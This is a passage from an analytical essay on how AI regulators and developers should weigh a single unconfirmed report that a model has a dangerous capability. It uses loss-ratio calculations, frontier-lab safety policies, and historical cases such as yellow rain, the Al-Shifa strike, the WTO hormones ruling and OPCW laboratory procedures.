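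The company's current policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that using or stealing their models won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument can rest on safeguards, such as filters that would stop anyone who tried to do the task. The first expert's success might not matter to an argument based on filters, provided the expert had been testing a version without them, but it would be a serious problem for a developer who argued that the model couldn't do the task.

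These are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all of them regardless of what its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy did commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

OpenAI has moved towards making developers prove safety. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that its models now have to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release. In a review like that, the developer has to answer a disputed success even if nobody has proved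 it.

### How probable does the danger have to be?

The loss ratio, L, turns this into a calculation. Count the loss from restricting a safe model as 1, so that the loss from missing a real danger is L. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, then:

- restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the restriction is wasted if the model is safe
- leaving it unrestricted has an expected loss of p × L

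Restriction is the better choice when p × L is greater than 1 − p. Dividing both sides by L and by 1 − p gives

p/(1 − p) > 1/L

The left side is the odds of danger, so this matches Kaur's rule. As a probability, the limit is 1/(1 + L).

| Loss ratio (L) | Restrict above | Before any tests (10%) | Sceptics' figure (4%) | Supporters' figure (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
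| 15 | 6.3% | Restrict | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 5 | 16.7% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

If missing the danger would be 100 times as bad as restricting a safe model (L = 100), the assessors should have restricted the model before anyone tested it, and neither the first expert's report nor the five failures change that decision. The argument about whether the other five were good enough affects the decision only if L is between about 1 and 22, because the sceptics and the first expert's supporters should both restrict the model above that range and leave it unrestricted below it.

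At L = 15, testing helps the developer if the sceptics are right. The assessors would have restricted the untested model, but they should lift the restriction once one success and five competent failures have lowered the probability to 4%.

L is the expected loss from missing a dangerous capability divided by the loss from restricting a safe model. Suppose restricting a safe model would cost $400 million in lost benefits, and a successful attack would do $200 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework covers harms on that scale, which it sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If there is a 1% chance that someone would use the capability to do that much damage, the expected loss from missing it is $2 billion, and L is 5. If there is a 20% chance, the expected loss is $40 billion, and L is 100. These figures are invented, but they show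 that two people can agree on everything about the tests and still disagree about L because one of them thinks attackers are much more likely to try, which more red-teaming won't settle.

A developer and a regulator may also reach different values. The developer bears much of the cost of restricting its product, but would probably pay for only part of the damage from an attack using the model. Its L is then lower than society's, which is a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

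L falls if restricting the model would achieve little, for example because a competitor already offers the same capability without safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements in that situation. Before doing so, it must confirm that the competitor offers the capability without safeguards, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor.

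### Smaller steps need less evidence

So far the choice has been between restricting the model and leaving it alone, but assessors can do many things in between, and the same rule covers all of them. They should take a step when the odds of danger exceed

cost of the step if the model is safe ÷ loss it prevents if the model is dangerous

If L = 5, we can count the harm of fully restricting a safe model as 100 units and the harm of missing a danger as 500. The assessors might instead be able to block only the dangerous subject, and only for users the developer hasn't vetted. If this did 10 units of harm when the model was safe and prevented 400 of the 500 units when it was dangerous, the assessors should do it when the odds of danger exceed 10/400, a probability of about 2.4%. At 4%, this narrower restriction would be worthwhile, but a full one would be an overreaction. OpenAI's Safety Advisory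 Group similarly aims to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The cheapest step is to preserve the evidence. The assessors need the complete logs, the product and a frozen copy of the exact model version, because without them nobody can later find out what happened. If this cost a hundredth of a unit and prevented only 1% of the loss, it would be worth doing at a probability of 0.2%. It is also urgent because developers withdraw and replace models.

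A retest doesn't prevent harm by itself, so assessors should judge it by whether its result could change what they do. If the probability starts at 4%, one success by a competent independent tester would raise it to 31%, well above the 16.7% needed for a full restriction. If it starts at 51%, three failures by testers as good as the first expert would reduce it to 13%, and the assessors could lift the restriction.

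A final finding that the model has the capability needs the most evidence, because it is hard to take back and other people will rely on it, perhaps to impose penalties or justify permanent rules. Suppose the assessors require 90% confidence before making one.

| Step | Lowest probability that justifies it at L = 5 | Sceptics' figure (4%) | Supporters' figure (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs, product and model version | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
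| Commission a targeted retest | Any, if the result could change the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Impose narrow, temporary limits | 2.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict the model fully | 16.7% | No | Yes |
| Find that the model has the capability | 90% | No | No |

The two camps should therefore agree on four of the five steps. They still disagree about full restriction, and a retest would help settle that.

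OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra. When it couldn't rule the capability out, it paused the riskiest work and arranged more tests. It made a formal finding only after weeks of further evidence. Its framework also commits it to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

### False accusations and limits that expire

If a small chance of danger is enough to restrict a model, a competitor could get it restricted by inventing a success, or a campaigner who opposes the product could do so by exaggerating a doubtful one. With L = 100, the threshold for restriction is about a 1% chance of danger. If the assessors already put the chance at 0.5%, any report with a likelihood ratio of 2 would be enough.

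This is a good objection to a rule that restricts a model whenever an expert reports success. It has less force against a rule based on odds, because assessors can include dishonesty in the false-positive rate. Suppose one tester in ten would claim success whatever happened. In the hypothetical case, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the probability after the first expert's report, before the five failures, falls from 53% to 30%.

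Assessors seldom know who would lie. They can make lying harder by acting on a report only after they have the product and a full log that matches the developer's records. They can also ask testers to declare financial interests.

Another answer is to have the limits expire unless someone confirms the result. A false accusation would then restrict the developer's sales for a few weeks or months instead of permanently. The idea is sensible, but how well it works depends largely on what counts as confirmation.

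In the earlier batch of 1,000 models, one campaign on each model produced 95 reported successes, 50 on dangerous models and 45 on safe ones. The assessors restrict all 95 models, then commission new campaigns that are independent of the first and have the same detection and false-positive rates. They lift the restrictions on every model that does not meet the standard for confirmation. The table shows the average results, counting the loss from restricting one safe model as 1 and setting L = 5. It excludes the cost of the tests and the losses from the temporary restrictions.

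| Standard for keeping the limits | Dangerous models freed (of 50) | Safe models still restricted (of 45) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lift them | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| A success in one new campaign | 25 | 2.3 | 127 |
| At least one success in four | 3.1 | 8.3 | 24 |
| At least two successes in four | 15.6 | 0.6 | 79 |

Lifting the limits after a single failed retest is worse than never lifting them, because it would lift them for half the dangerous models. Keeping the limits if at least one of four campaigns succeeds works much better. Requiring more successes would suit a final finding that a model is dangerous, where a mistake about a safe model matters more, but it is a bad standard for deciding when to lift the limits.

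OpenAI uses the opposite default in its internal monitoring. If an automated monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes sense when checking is quick and a pause affects one training run. If a regulator applied the same rule to a product that millions of people use, a single false report could keep the product restricted until the developer could disprove it.

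An expiry date on the limits also gives a developer that controls access to the model a reason to block the retest until that date. The countdown should therefore run only while independent testers have the original version of the model, the first expert's logs and enough time to run their campaigns.

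## How have states and international bodies treated a positive finding that others could not confirm?

No AI treaty body appears to have ruled yet on a demonstration of a dangerous capability that others couldn't repeat. Governments have faced a similar problem with chemical weapons, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to decide how far a government may rely on one dissenting scientist. In both chemical weapons cases discussed here, the United States acted on a positive laboratory result before anyone else had confirmed it. It accused the Soviet Union of breaking two treaties in one case and fired cruise missiles at a factory in the other.

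### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s, refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, told Western officials that aircraft were poisoning their villages. Many described a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and some handed in leaves with yellow spots a few millimetres across. Fighters in Cambodia made similar claims. On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of fungal toxins in samples from the region. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies, which would have violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

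The physical evidence was one analysis of one sample. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) traced the sample's history through declassified documents. In March 1981 a Thai army officer gave an American official some vegetation from Cambodia. Khmer Rouge officials had seen no aircraft spraying there, and a State Department doctor who examined the patients blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. Part of the vegetation went to a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, with a note that mould had grown on it. The laboratory reported trichothecenes, a family of fungal toxins. When the State Department asked to publish the result, the army's intelligence analysts thought this "ill-advised" without further tests. Haig gave his speech 13 days later.

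The Minnesota laboratory later reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University found them in one more sample. Government laboratories could not confirm any of this. According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), the US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either.

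The army and Porton Down also tested portions of a yellow powder in which Minnesota had reported 143 parts per million of the toxin T-2. Both laboratories should have been able to detect a few parts per million, and neither found any. If each laboratory would detect that much toxin 95% of the time and never report it in a clean sample, one negative result would divide the odds that the powder contained the toxin by 20, and two independent ones by 400.

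Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories tested for them. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, cites a US Navy finding that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Such rapid decay might explain some of the negative results, but it makes some of the positive ones harder to believe. The Minnesota laboratory received the yellow powder seven months after the alleged attack. Refugees usually gave blood weeks after the attacks they reported, and experiments on monkeys suggested that a blood test for T-2's breakdown product would be useful for only about six hours after exposure.

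The Minnesota laboratory also had a high risk of false positives, because it had spent years working with much larger amounts of the same toxins, and traces left on equipment can contaminate a sample. An internal army report from 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 people tested as controls, or 16%, although the US government said the laboratory had found trichothecenes only in samples from alleged attacks. Minnesota had reported positives in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. At those rates, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. Even that may be too high, because the controls may have had a different diet, and Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of five of 270 people in Thailand who hadn't reported any attack.

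In January 1982, more than two years after refugees handed in the first samples, a scientist at Porton Down found under a microscope that one was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to keep the toxins in victims' lungs. But the pollen came from local plants, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on the same leaf. In 1984 Matthew Meselson and two bee experts watched wild honeybees in Thailand cover an acre or more with yellow droppings. The bees flew too high for people to see them easily.

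The United Nations sent a group of experts to investigate, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let them visit the alleged attack sites. In December 1982 the group reported that it couldn't call the allegations proven but "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence". The United States repeated its charge in reports to Congress and, as of 2001, hadn't withdrawn it. Britain supported the charge in 1982 and didn't publish Porton Down's negative results until 1986. In the meantime, some American officials and journalists claimed that Britain was holding back results that confirmed the charge.

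Some people still defend the American position. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), an oral history from the American side, includes recollections of intelligence that Soviet-supplied chemicals were in Laos. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, although they couldn't make a definitive judgement. Meselson and Robinson conclude that neither side used chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents. Meselson had been a leading critic of the charge since 1983, so he isn't neutral, but many of the negative results came from the US Army, whose own government had made the accusation.

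The laboratory evidence for toxins now looks very weak. That doesn't rule out the use of a chemical weapon, and Tucker suggests that an unidentified agent may have been involved. Supporting that narrower possibility would require evidence other than Minnesota's results.

### One soil sample from Sudan

On 20 August 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, in retaliation for the bombings of two US embassies in Africa. American officials claimed the factory was helping Osama bin Laden's network make the nerve agent VX. Their main public evidence was one soil sample, secretly collected near the factory, that they said contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. CBS News quoted Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons expert, as saying that "soil samples don't lie".

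The analysis of a soil sample can still be wrong. Tucker points out that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and that nobody had tested control samples to rule out a contaminant such as pesticide residue. Nor had anyone verified the *chain of custody*, the record of who handled the sample and when. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the factory wasn't among the previously suspected Sudanese sites, which is a reason to start with a low prior.

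Rouhi (1999) reports in *Analytical credibility* that the soil sample was supposedly collected two months before the attack and analysed a month later, which would have left the United States about a month to have a second laboratory check it. According to Human Rights Watch, after the attack the US government refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil and rejected Sudan's request for a UN investigation.

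The factory's owner, Salah Idris, hired the chemist Thomas Tullius to oversee new tests. World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, reports that the samples came from 13 locations, including a septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. These tests are better documented than the American one, but the owner paid for them, and they used different material collected after the strike. They make it less likely that the factory produced EMPTA, but they don't show whether the original sample contained any. A second laboratory could have answered that question if it had received half of the original soil, though even a confirmed result wouldn't have shown who put the EMPTA there.

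The Chemical Weapons Convention was in force in 1998, but Disarmament Diplomacy's *Sudan Accedes to CWC* (1999) reports that Sudan didn't join until May 1999. The treaty's inspectors therefore had no right to enter the factory in 1998. The American case failed to persuade international opinion, and the factory's owner sued. The decision to strike looks worse than the evidence alone would suggest because a missile strike can't be reversed. If the United States had frozen the factory's assets or demanded an inspection, it could have changed course when the new tests found nothing.

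### One dissenting expert at the WTO

In 1998 the WTO ruled on a case that involved disputed expert opinion rather than a disputed laboratory result. The United States and Canada had challenged a ban by the European Communities (EC), now part of the European Union, on meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. WTO rules generally require a country that restricts food imports on health grounds to base the restriction on a risk assessment.

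In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected an earlier panel's requirement that a risk assessment reach a single conclusion matching mainstream scientific opinion. According to an account from the EU side, archived by the University of Reading, the Appellate Body held that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected scientists".

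The EC still lost. George Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the panel, had estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The Appellate Body decided that his estimate wasn't enough to outweigh studies that reached the opposite conclusion, because those studies dealt specifically with hormone residues in such meat and his opinion didn't come from his own research on those residues.

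The dispute continued for years, and European exports still faced sanctions in the United States and Canada when the WTO adopted follow-up rulings in November 2008. WTO (2008) reports that the EC nonetheless welcomed those rulings because it thought they gave countries more freedom to protect health when the science was uncertain.

The 1998 ruling gives the regulator in the hypothetical case some support for acting on the first expert's report, even if the five failures have convinced most other experts that the model is safe. The first expert also has one advantage over Lucier, having tested the model in dispute. But the success was on a harmless stand-in task, so the regulator would still need evidence that the same model could do the dangerous one. The comparison is limited because the Appellate Body was deciding whether a trade restriction had an adequate scientific basis, not whether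 the hormones were dangerous. The Appellate Body also described only what a government may do, so a regulator could ignore the first expert without contradicting the ruling.

### How chemical weapons inspectors check a result

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has procedures that would have prevented many of the problems with yellow rain and Al-Shifa. Its inspectors split each sample on site. If a sample needs testing elsewhere, they send it to at least two independent, accredited laboratories, according to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*.

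The laboratories also receive material prepared by the OPCW. This includes a *matrix blank*, which is similar to the real sample but doesn't contain the chemical, and a *spiked control*, which contains chemicals added deliberately. OPCW (2003) describes an exercise in which staff began preparing both before the real samples arrived from Singapore, using the field team's description of how those samples looked.

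| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Decide in advance how many samples to collect, and of what kind | Collecting material until something suspicious turns up |
| Record everyone who handles a sample | Substitution, tampering or contamination on the way |
| Split the sample where inspectors collect it | A result that nobody can check on the same material |
| Test a matrix blank | A false positive from the background material or dirty equipment |
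| Test a spiked control | A false negative from a method that misses the chemical |
| Use at least two laboratories | A mistake that only one laboratory makes |
| Set regular proficiency tests | Relying on a laboratory that can't do the work |

Science & Technology Review (2003) describes the three demanding proficiency tests that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had to pass over 11 months. Other accredited laboratories prepared the samples and graded the results. The samples contained extremely dilute traces of chemical weapons, along with other chemicals meant to confuse the analysis. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation doesn't reveal which laboratory worked on which case, partly to protect the laboratories' independence.

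Minnesota's first analysis included one control sample of vegetation, which tested negative, but a single control is unlikely to reveal even a high error rate. If the laboratory's false-positive rate was 16%, as the later control results suggest, a clean sample would still test negative 84% of the time.

Two laboratories also can't correct a mistake that happens before they receive the sample. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports the chemical in 5% of clean samples, and these errors are independent, so both make the mistake only 0.25% of the time. But if one sample in 100 is accidentally contaminated with the chemical before inspectors split it, both laboratories could correctly report a chemical that was never at the site. The false-positive rate would rise to about 1.2%. A third laboratory would reduce it only to about 1.0%, so the inspectors would do better to protect the sample from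 contamination.

### What assessors could copy from this procedure

The nearest equivalent to a split sample in AI is a frozen copy of the exact model version, with complete logs of the disputed campaign. In some ways it is better than a soil sample, because assessors can copy it perfectly, testing doesn't use it up, and it doesn't decay the way chemical samples do. The OPCW's scientific advisers have had to consider how long stored chemical samples can still give credible results.

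But the first expert tested more than the model file. Assessors also need the same tools, settings and surrounding software, or they may repeat Tullius's problem of testing something different from the original. They need a chain of custody too, because the developer usually holds the model. On the day of the test, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if the file did. Assessors could then check months later that they had received the same model.

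Blanks and spiked controls also have counterparts in AI testing, namely models known to lack the capability and models known to have it. The comparison fails for the expert's skill, which nobody can divide or copy. When Porton Down received part of the yellow powder, it could test its method on a known amount of toxin. A second expert who receives the frozen model can see from the logs what the first expert typed, but not necessarily how they chose it. The five failures in the hypothetical case therefore can't count for as much as Porton Down's negative results unless the assessors know how often those five people find a capability that is present. Regular proficiency tests on models known to have the capability could measure this.

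It would also be a mistake to require two experts to succeed before taking any action, by analogy with the two laboratories. Two halves of a well-mixed soil sample have the same contents, so two good laboratories should usually agree. Expert campaigns are much less reliable. If each of two experts has a 50% chance of finding a real capability, both will find it only 25% of the time. If each has a 6% chance, both will find it less than 0.4% of the time. A regulator that waited for two successes before imposing even temporary limits would miss most dangerous models.

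Governments may also have to act before the checks are complete. Douglas Feith, a former official in the Reagan administration, told Tucker that waiting for scientific proof about yellow rain would have put thousands of lives at risk. He thought the evidence justified expressing concern publicly, even if it wasn't enough to convict the Soviet Union. Tucker largely accepts that the standard of proof should depend on the action, with sanctions requiring more evidence than a request to inspect. But he argues that the only uncertainty left should be what careful work could not resolve.

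Tucker's condition answers most of Feith's argument, because some of the missing checks would have been quick. One scientist with an ordinary microscope discovered the pollen. When an AI capability is disputed, a second person may need only minutes to score the original answer, so an emergency would rarely justify skipping that check.

Tucker also wants governments to publish the evidence for an accusation, even if that exposes secret sources. This advice is less suitable for AI, because publishing the transcript of a successful campaign could help others repeat it. The OPCW's confidentiality agreements with its laboratories are a better model. Assessors could give the full transcript to several vetted testing teams and publish only how many campaigns each team ran and how many succeeded. Before the retests begin, they should commit to publishing those numbers, so that nobody can mistake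 unpublished failures for secret confirmation, as happened with Porton Down's results.
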